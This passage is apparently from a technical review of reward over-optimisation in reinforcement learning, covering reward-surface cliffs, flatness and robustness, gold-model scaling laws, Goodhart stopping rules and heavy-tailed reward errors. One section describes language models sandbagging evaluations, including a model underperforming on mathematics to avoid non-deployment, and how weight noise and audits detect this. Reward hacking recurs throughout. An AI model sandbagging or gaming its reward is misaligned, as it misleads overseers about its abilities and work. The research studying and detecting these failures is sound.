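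The policy also coped with some changes it had not seen in training, which was not guaranteed in advance. When every training world had a torso mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied, the policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied too. The reward was known in every test world, so the experiment shows how well a policy transfers between worlds but doesn't test whether the reward formula itself is flawed.

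Later experiments have confirmed this weakness. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) tested PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a successor to TRPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. Making the hopper's torso 20% heavier cut PPO's return from 3,215 to 1,556. RNAC, a newer algorithm designed for robustness, did little better, falling from 3,303 to 1,759. RARL, which trains the policy against an adversary that disturbs the robot, fell only from 3,136 to 3,078.

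Researchers still disagree about whether robustness must reduce performance. Rajeswaran and colleagues reported no significant loss, and later theory suggested that the best policy and the robust policy might be the same. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compares standard training with training against an adversary and finds that the two goals still conflict in practice.

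### Cliffs along the training direction

Researchers can also keep the physics fixed and perturb the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The expected return as a function of all the weights is called the "reward surface". In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped this surface around trained PPO policies in 27 common test environments, including 12 Atari games and 10 simulated robots.

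The size of a weight perturbation has no natural unit. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next leaves the outputs unchanged but changes the effect of adding 0.1 to a weight. Sullivan and colleagues accounted for this in random directions by scaling the perturbation of each group of weights to the group's size. The resulting surfaces looked very similar across 18 retrained policies in each of four environments.

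Random directions are almost always perpendicular to the direction of training, so they can miss what the policy would encounter with further training. The researchers therefore also followed the policy gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest at the current weights. They estimated it from a million steps of experience, scaled it to length 1 and measured returns up to a distance of 0.4. In nearly every environment they found occasional cliffs, where the return stayed level or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. A gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, so the return can still collapse a short distance along it.

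A drop in return counted as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04. The drop also had to cover at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that environment, because some returns were very noisy. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the average standard error was 65% of the mean.

Sullivan and colleagues tested whether cliffs seen in plots affect training. They took 12 saved policies that faced cliffs and 12 that did not, and trained each a little further, comparing PPO with A2C, an older algorithm without PPO's limit on each update. In one typical setting, A2C's return fell by 7.0% at the cliffs and rose by 4.4% elsewhere, while PPO's fell by 0.2% at the cliffs and 0.1% elsewhere. Across all eight settings, A2C's return at the cliffs fell by between 0.3% and 8.5%.

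The A2C results are good evidence that the cliffs are real. The evidence that PPO avoids them is weaker, because its return changed by at most 0.4% in either direction even where there was no cliff, so its steps may have been too small to cause a large drop. Sullivan and colleagues did not isolate which part of PPO was responsible, and they deliberately used some poor settings to make sure the algorithms took large enough steps. They also warn that changing the axis scale can make a gentle slope look like a cliff or hide a real one.

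### Flat reward and robustness

Lee and Yoon asked whether a policy that tolerates changes to its weights also tolerates changes to its actions and its environment. They call a maximum of the expected return flat within radius E if no weight change smaller than E alters that return. A small weight change ε shifts the policy's average action by about Jε, where the matrix J measures how sensitive the actions are to the weights. If the weight change doesn't affect the return, the resulting shift in actions must not affect it either.

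Their proposition states that such a policy tolerates action changes up to a size Δ*, where

Δ* ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²)

The inequality bounds Δ* only from above, so it does not guarantee that the policy tolerates any particular disturbance. A lower bound would require that weight changes can push the actions in every direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a later extension to reward hacking in language-model training, assumes this explicitly by requiring J to have full row rank. It also allows a small loss of return within the radius, which is more realistic than perfect flatness. But its proof assumes Gaussian actions, whereas a language model chooses from a discrete set of tokens.

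Lee and Yoon combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small weight change that harms the score most, computes the gradient at those altered weights, and applies it to the original ones. This makes training less likely to settle on high scores that depend on very precise weights. They trained each method five times on three simulated robots and averaged 100 test runs per evaluation. The table shows returns at normal torso mass and with 20% added, and the largest curvature of the surface around the trained weights.

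| Robot | Method | Largest curvature | Normal mass | 20% heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 15,193 | 4,837 | 3,865 |
| HalfCheetah | SAM+PPO | 276 | 6,562 | 6,210 |
| Hopper | PPO | 131 | 3,215 | 1,556 |
| Hopper | SAM+PPO | 81 | 3,499 | 3,508 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 7,240 | 4,957 | 782 |
| Walker2d | SAM+PPO | 272 | 5,205 | 5,284 |

On each robot, the flatter policy lost less when the torso became heavier. It also had a higher return at normal mass. Action noise reduced returns more, but the flatter policy again did better. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the hopper's return fell from 3,766 to 2,312 under SAM+PPO and from 3,217 to 1,467 under PPO.

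Curvature is a poor predictor of fragility across different robots, however. PPO's surface was far flatter on the hopper than on HalfCheetah, yet the heavier torso reduced the hopper's return by 52% and HalfCheetah's by only 20%. An investigator therefore cannot set a curvature threshold for fragility, just as a supervisor cannot set a cutoff for H. The measure is useful for comparing policies on the same task.

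Others have since used flatness to reduce reward hacking. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on the lowest reward found within a small distance of each image, so that a high score counts for less if a slight alteration would remove it. The paper reports that hacking fell most when training flattened the reward with respect to both the images and the weights. This is evidence that sharp rewards contribute to hacking in image generators, but it does not show that every sharp policy is hacking its reward.

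### Why every optimum bends downwards

It would be tempting to perturb a policy's weights, find a negative second difference and conclude that the policy exploits its proxy. But any well-tuned policy gives that result. If the weights θ are a local maximum of the score J, then for small Δ

J(θ + Δ) ≤ J(θ) and J(θ − Δ) ≤ J(θ)

The average of the two perturbed scores cannot exceed the unperturbed score, so H is zero or negative whether or not the policy exploits the reward.

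Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight θ, its proxy score is 10 − (θ − 3)² and its true score is 10 − (θ − 2)². Training on the proxy ends at θ = 3. With Δ = 1, the proxy scores are 9, 10 and 9, so H is −1. An earlier policy at θ = 1 has proxy scores of 1, 6 and 9, and its H is also −1. The negative sign at the end of training is therefore not evidence of over-optimisation, because the proxy curve bent just as much before the policy was over-optimised.

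The comparison with a less optimised policy is informative when the size of H changes. If the same perturbation gave an H of −1 early in training and −20 later, the later score would depend on much more precise weights. To be comparable, the perturbations have to be scaled to the weights, as Sullivan and colleagues did for random directions. The investigator should also try several sizes and directions, since a cliff may lie along only one direction.

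Sharpness can increase greatly even when a controller is not exploiting a flaw in its objective. In a simple navigation task, Lee and Yoon's PPO agent took the shortest path to its goal through a narrow gap between two obstacles, where a small error could cause a collision. The SAM+PPO agent kept a safer distance. The PPO agent was fragile, but it was doing its assigned task. Likewise, the optimal controller in Doyle's example becomes more fragile as q and σ grow, without exploiting any flaw in its cost function.

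A commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that reward hacking is generally more brittle than other strategies. The commenter argues that people draw the line between hacking and honest work, and that nothing in the model or the reward function has to correspond to it. The commenter proposes testing this directly by measuring the reward around known hacking solutions and comparing it with the reward elsewhere.

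True scores at the perturbed weights would be more useful than any measure of sharpness. In the example with one weight, the true scores at θ = 2, 3 and 4 are 10, 9 and 6. Their second difference is again −1, but moving the weight back from 3 to 2 raises the true score and lowers the proxy. This is direct evidence of over-optimisation, and an investigator can see it only by measuring the true objective.

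Changes in physics are easier to interpret because training does not set the robot's mass, so the return may rise or fall when the mass changes, as it did for SAM+PPO in the table above. A milder version of the same problem remains. A policy optimised at a mass of 6 can at best match the ideal policy for any other mass, so its return tends to fall faster than the task's difficulty alone would explain. The investigator therefore needs to know what a suitable policy could achieve at each mass. Rajeswaran and colleagues had this information because their robust policy worked at nearly every mass where the specialised ones failed.

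### When noise raises a language model's score

Random noise in a language model's weights normally lowers its test scores. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for cases where noise raises the scores of sandbagging models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance so that a model seems too weak to need restrictions. The researchers reasoned that noise might disrupt the underperformance before it destroyed the model's ability.

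They added Gaussian noise to the weights at 100 strengths, with standard deviations up to 0.01, and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. They measured improvement as the best score from any noisy version divided by the score without noise. Some models had prompts that told them to answer wrongly. Others were "password-locked", meaning developers had trained them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

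Noise improved the sandbagging models on every benchmark. On a set of school science questions, Phi-3-medium's ratio was 10.3 when it was told to fail and 1.03 otherwise. A password-locked DeepSeek model had a ratio of 5.0 on school mathematics without the password and 1.0 with it. In a more natural case, Mistral Large was given a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, although it was instructed to do its best. Two noisy versions got all 30 right, and neither mentioned the note's incentive in its written reasoning.

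The ratio exaggerates the effect in two ways. Taking the best of about 500 noisy scores will often produce a small gain by luck, and normal models had ratios as high as 1.14, while one sandbagging model's ratio was only 1.18. Models told to answer wrongly can also score below chance, so noise that reduced them to guessing would count as an improvement. Phi-3-medium must have started below 10% to improve tenfold, so guessing among four options would have raised its score about two and a half times. Guessing cannot explain the rest of that rise, or the gains on the mathematics problems, which have no options to guess from.

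A classifier based on the ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training. Half of the cases were sandbaggers, so its precision would be far lower if sandbagging were rare.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a tougher trial by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some password-locked to underperform and some harmless but trained to behave oddly. A second team had to find the sandbaggers. It classified one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

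The second team did not use weight noise during the game. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They saw some promise in it but judged it unreliable, and found no strong evidence that it would have won the game. They also cite mixed results from earlier work on password-locked models.

Their main difficulty was that noise did not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, in which a model performs below its ability because nobody has prompted or trained it well for the task. This is expected from the argument about optima. If the measured score rises substantially under noise, the weights were not at a maximum of that score. That is true of both kinds of model, so the rise does not show whether the underperformance was intentional.

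Using training to detect sandbagging had a similar weakness. A single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples of the test task to remove any underperformance, whatever its cause.

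## How true quality rises and falls as a reward model is optimised

To find how much optimisation would have been best, an investigator has to measure true quality at many stages of optimisation, because perturbing a finished policy does not show this. These measurements are expensive if people do the judging. Telling a 52% preference from an even split, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

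### The gold-model experiment

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following written instructions. They used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The labels recorded which response was preferred but not by how much, like the human choices used to train an ordinary reward model.

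The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generated n responses to a prompt and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. This left the policy's weights unchanged, and a larger n meant stronger selection. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO to update the weights, with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

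They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Sampling 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of 2.4. Sampling 60,000 gives a divergence of about 10 and a d of 3.2, so sixty times as many samples raise d by less than 1.

With both methods, the gold score averaged over many prompts rose and then fell, while the average proxy score kept rising. Results for single prompts were much more erratic. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score answered "a sponge" and had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top response was "a tornado", which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was "a pothole", with a gold score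 of 0.55.

### Two curves and their peaks

If the starting policy's average gold score is set to zero, these formulas describe the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts the rise.

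For best-of-n, the gold score has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). The curve is symmetrical about this peak, so at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. It then falls more slowly than it rose and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The formula cannot be right near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without that defect, but these either predicted later scores less well or needed an extra coefficient.

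The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They attribute most of β to the extremal variant, because the regressional variant cannot make the gold score fall when errors are normally distributed. Heavy-tailed errors could also make it fall.

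### What changes the coefficients

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

A small change in β can move the reinforcement-learning peak a long way. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79, and the divergence there rises from about 7 to about 20. An investigator who slightly overestimates β would therefore stop much too early, and one who underestimates it would optimise far past the peak.

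More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a better gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

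"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. In this setup it worked like early stopping, though the researchers warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

Collecting new preference data during training should help more. If developers train a new proxy after each of k equal stages, and the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gains an extra term, βd log k. Taken literally, this term multiplies both the maximum gain and the distance at which it occurs by k. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short, and they did not test how many stages would be useful.

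### The second difference on the best-of-n curve

The second difference applies directly to these curves if the amount of optimisation, d, plays the part of the shock. For best-of-n,

H = [R(d + Δ) + R(d − Δ)]/2 − R(d) = −βΔ²

The terms containing d cancel, so H is the same everywhere on the curve. The table shows this for α = 1, β = 0.1 and Δ = 2.

| d | R(d − 2) | R(d) | R(d + 2) | Slope at d | H |
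|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

At d = 3 more optimisation still helps, at d = 5 the policy is at its best, and at d = 8 it is badly over-optimised. H is −0.4 in all three cases, so we can tell whether the peak has passed from the slope but not from H.

H measures how much true quality is lost on average when an engineer misjudges the amount of optimisation. Suppose an engineer aims for d = 3 but is equally likely to end up at 1 or 5. Undershooting loses 1.2 and overshooting gains 0.4, so the average loss is 0.4. If the target is d = 8 and the error is still 2 in either direction, undershooting gains 0.8 and overshooting loses 1.6, which again gives an average loss of 0.4. A larger β increases the average loss for the same uncertainty.

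The same three gold scores also give the slope at d, which is [R(d + Δ) − R(d − Δ)]/(2Δ). Together, the slope and H locate the peak, because its distance from d is the slope divided by 2β. At d = 3 this distance is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which correctly puts the peak at d = 5. The calculation assumes that the curve is quadratic, and errors in the three scores can shift the answer considerably if β is small.

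The values in the table were chosen for easy arithmetic and are unrealistic for best-of-n, where reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning does reach such distances, but its quality curve has a different shape, for which H is approximately −βΔ²/(2d) and moves toward zero as optimisation continues. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and Δ = 1, H is −0.105 at d = 2, where quality is still rising, and −0.025 at d = 8, where it is falling. Someone who treated a strongly negative H as a warning would therefore stop the healthy policy at d = 2 and approve the over-optimised one at d = 8.

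The test would not help on the proxy score either, because that score rises almost in a straight line with d. Its second difference is therefore close to zero on both sides of the gold peak.

### Why the true reward turns downwards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation for the fall, which the formulas only describe, in environments with a finite number of states and actions. The paper represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to one direction through it.

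Optimisation moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from this one, the true reward rises too, at least while the policy is in the interior. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

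In a simple example, each policy is a point (x, y) on a plane. The proxy reward is y and the true reward is y − x, so the directions in which they rise fastest are 45 degrees apart. No policy can lie above the line y = 1 + x/2 or have an x greater than 2. Optimising the proxy from (0, 0) first moves the policy straight up to (0, 1), and both rewards rise from 0 to 1. The policy then moves along the line to (2, 2), where the proxy reward is 2 but the true reward is back to 0. The proxy ignores x throughout, but this does no harm until the policy reaches the line and x starts to rise.

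A policy usually meets many faces during training. Each one changes the policy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall after any of these turns. The proxy reward also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn, because the path bends further away from the proxy's direction. This explains why the true reward is more likely to fall as optimisation continues, and less likely to fall when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

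### A stopping rule that needs one angle

Karwowski and colleagues turned this explanation into a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If J is the expected proxy reward and η the occupancy measure, training stops at the first policy i for which

[J(i + 1) − J(i)] / ‖η(i + 1) − η(i)‖ < ‖R‖ sin θ

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. On the right, ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that no policy can affect.

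The sine comes from the worst case. If the next step makes an angle ψ with the proxy's direction, it gains ‖R‖ cos ψ of proxy reward per unit of distance. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further from the step, so the step can lower the true reward only if ψ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos ψ < sin θ. In the example on the plane, the second stretch gains 0.45 of proxy reward per unit of distance, which is less than sin 45° ≈ 0.71, so the rule stops at (0, 1), where the true reward peaks.

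If θ really is an upper limit, the rule guarantees that no step taken before stopping lowers the true reward. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also declines steadily along the path, the chosen policy has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on that path. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule.

The rule can also stop too soon. In the same example, the true reward could have been y + x, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy. That reward is 1 at (0, 1) but would have reached 4 at (2, 2). The rule gives the same result in this case as in the harmful one, because the proxy and the angle are the same in both.

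The researchers tested the early-stopping rule in small grid worlds, decision trees and randomly generated environments. They sampled pairs of reward functions and mixed each pair in different proportions to produce proxies at various angles from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. With the rule it never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

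The 19.3% figure includes even slight falls and depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often language-model training goes wrong. It does show that an imperfect proxy often causes no fall, even under full optimisation.

The rule is hard to use on a language model for two reasons. The occupancy measure would have to cover an enormous number of possible texts, so developers could only estimate it from samples, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that such estimates may be noisy and require a lot of computation. Developers would also need a trustworthy value for θ. Expert judgements of the true reward could supply one, so the rule would reduce but not remove the need for true scores during training.

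### Newer models and other measures of quality

The rise and fall have reappeared with newer models and training methods. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a policy with about 500 million parameters against a proxy that agreed with their gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. Averaged over five runs, the gold score peaked at 1.20 under PPO, at a divergence of 27, and at 1.27 under GRPO, at a divergence of 39. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The proxy scores at those peaks were 2.35 and 2.80, about twice the gold scores.

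The difference between 27 and 39 supports a warning from Gao and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise true quality and to lower it. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same policy and proxy.

Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of the proxy. Over-optimisation was strongest with a proxy that agreed with the gold model only 73.6% of the time. With one that agreed 95.2% of the time, the training methods gave similar results, and those designed to resist over-optimisation had less of an advantage. In the main experiment, two methods that combined several proxies into an ensemble reached lower peak gold-model scores than ordinary PPO.

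The amount of preference data, which had no clean formula in 2022, now has a proposed one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

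σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses in the data that would suit a given prompt. The first term reflects how far the policy may move. The second reflects how much the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2pM) above average.

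The researchers found that square-root curves of this type explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. They recommend letting the divergence limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many responses.

The gain in this formula levels off instead of falling. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy for which the gain stays close to the limit however large the divergence becomes. Limited data can therefore stop true quality from improving without making it fall. For true quality to fall, the proxy must also give high scores to responses that are worse than average.

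Best-of-n can also improve without limit if the proxy ranks every response correctly, because it then always selects the truly best response in the sample, and a larger sample cannot lower average true quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a proxy is optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

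For problems with checkable answers, researchers can study the fall in true quality without a gold model. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. As n grows, accuracy can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its direction at small n depends on whether a typical correct response outscores a typical incorrect one, and its direction at large n depends on which group has the higher extreme scores.

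If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls when correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread. The highest scores of the two groups meet at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and incorrect (w) responses. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. An investigator who stopped sampling at n = 100 would see the decline in the first case and miss it completely in the second.

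The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact peak. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores fit their predictions. In the pattern they describe, the score declines and then improves, so a falling score early on doesn't always mean that the best point has passed.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, gives little information about these extremes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* makes a similar point about best-of-n.

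That 2026 paper notes that a learned reward may be accurate on a policy's typical outputs but inaccurate on those best-of-n selects. The paper measures performance by win rate, the share of comparisons in which one response beats another, whereas earlier work that found best-of-n suboptimal used expected reward. A win rate counts a narrow loss and a severe one equally, so it can stay high while the average reward falls.

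### How far a gold model can stand for people

In the gold-model experiment, the gold score is the true objective by definition. The experiment can therefore measure the gap between proxy and gold scores exactly, but it leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

The riddle shows how the gold score can differ from true quality. The pothole got a gold score of 0.55 and the sponge got 0.48, although a sponge is the standard answer. Sampling 30,000 responses therefore gave a better result than sampling 10 according to the gold score, but most people who know the riddle would disagree.

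If people's scores fall relative to the gold score as optimisation continues, they peak earlier. Suppose the gold curve has α = 1 and β = 0.1, and people's scores are lower than the gold score by 0.05d². Their curve then has β = 0.15 and peaks at d = 3.3 with a score of 1.67. If optimisation stopped at the gold peak, d = 5, people's score would be only 1.25.

Shared errors are one reason to expect such a shortfall. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other, and their gold and proxy models had the same GPT-3 architecture. If both overrate long answers, for instance, the gold score will not fall when the policy exploits that bias. Wang and colleagues' proxy agreed with their gold model 95.2% of the time, but both are versions of the DeBERTa-v3-large network, so some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

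Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones, since people often disagree about which response is better. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with random noise in the labels and found that it still fitted well. But random noise is easier to average out than a consistent human mistake, such as preferring an answer that merely looks correct.

Like any reward model, a gold model is less reliable on the unfamiliar responses that heavy optimisation produces. The gold score is therefore least certain at the far end of the curve, where the fall is largest. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

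Stiennon and colleagues observed the fall with human labellers, so it is not just a product of gold models. But a gold model may still put the peak in the wrong place. Developers could check this by collecting human scores for a few policies on either side of the predicted peak. If people already prefer less optimised policies at the predicted peak, the gold model has put it too late.

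## Why the tail of the reward error matters

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. A few very large scoring errors can also stop true quality from improving. A penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy, which Lambert reports is still the most common restraint on this kind of training in 2026, may not help. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when that penalty can make up for errors in the reward.

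They write the proxy reward of an output as U = V + X, where V is its true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

The reward error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A distribution where this chance falls as t⁻² is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

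### A huge reward for a small divergence

Suppose the chance of an error above t is t⁻² for every t above 1. Under the starting policy, one output in a trillion has an error above 1,000,000. Now suppose training raises that share to 0.1% and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of outputs alone. The KL divergence is then

0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / (1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02

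The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. By comparison, the earlier shift from even odds to 90–10 measured 0.37 nats. Yet each of the outputs that moved has an error above 1,000,000, so they raise the average proxy reward by at least 1,000. The actual rise is about 2,000, because errors beyond t average 2t under this distribution.

Moving fewer outputs further into the tail produces even less KL divergence. In every row of the table, the share moved is 1,000/t, so the average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000. The last column gives the KL divergence of the same move if the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ.

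| Threshold t | Share moved beyond t | KL with tail t⁻² | KL with tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.52 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000027 | 1,000 |

The proof for heavy tails in general uses the same construction. Kwa and colleagues move a share c/t of the outputs beyond t, which raises the average by roughly c or more and costs at most about

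(c/t) · log[1 / P(X > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. Therefore, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, there are other distributions with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as small as you like. With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals t, and the KL divergence stays near c however large t gets.

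When the error has a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average error can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The way to achieve a given rise with the least divergence is to multiply the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its error. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, raising its average by g this way requires a divergence of g − log(1 + g) nats. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a rise of at most about 0.21, and a rise of 1,000 requires about 993 nats.

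These results about distributions of reward also apply to language models. A model builds its output by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each finished text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then work out the next-token probabilities that would produce the new distribution. The divergence is no larger than it was for the reward distributions. None of this requires error and utility to be independent.

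### What a small divergence leaves open

If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy must have almost the same average utility, but it may still have an enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimisation fails to improve true utility, not that it does harm.

The same arithmetic can allow great harm if rare outputs are very bad. In the example, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to make a one-in-a-trillion event a billion times more common. In a system that produces a million outputs a day, such an event would go from happening about once in 2,700 years to 1,000 times a day. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats cannot lower its average by more than 0.1. This guarantee fails if utility has no lower bound, so a small average KL divergence does not show that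 a policy is safe.

Training may never find these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, where a policy can raise its score by making its hacked outputs more extreme. If those outputs already account for most of the average reward, the policy loses little reward by giving up some ordinary quality.

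They tested this by training Pythia 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on a deliberately flawed reward. They used an ordinary reward model's score to stand in for true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its outputs contained huge numbers of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. PPO can therefore find this kind of policy when one exists, although the researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it. Whether such policies exist for real reward models depends on the tails of those models.

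### Good outputs and lucky ones

Optimisation without a KL penalty can also have this weakness. Suppose a developer accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, and that error and utility are independent. An output with utility 1 passes if its error is above t − 1, while an output with utility 0 passes only if its error is above t. The table shows how many times more likely the better output is to pass.

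| Threshold t | Error tail t⁻² | Error tail e⁻ᵗ | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 110 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 2.7 | over 10⁴³ |

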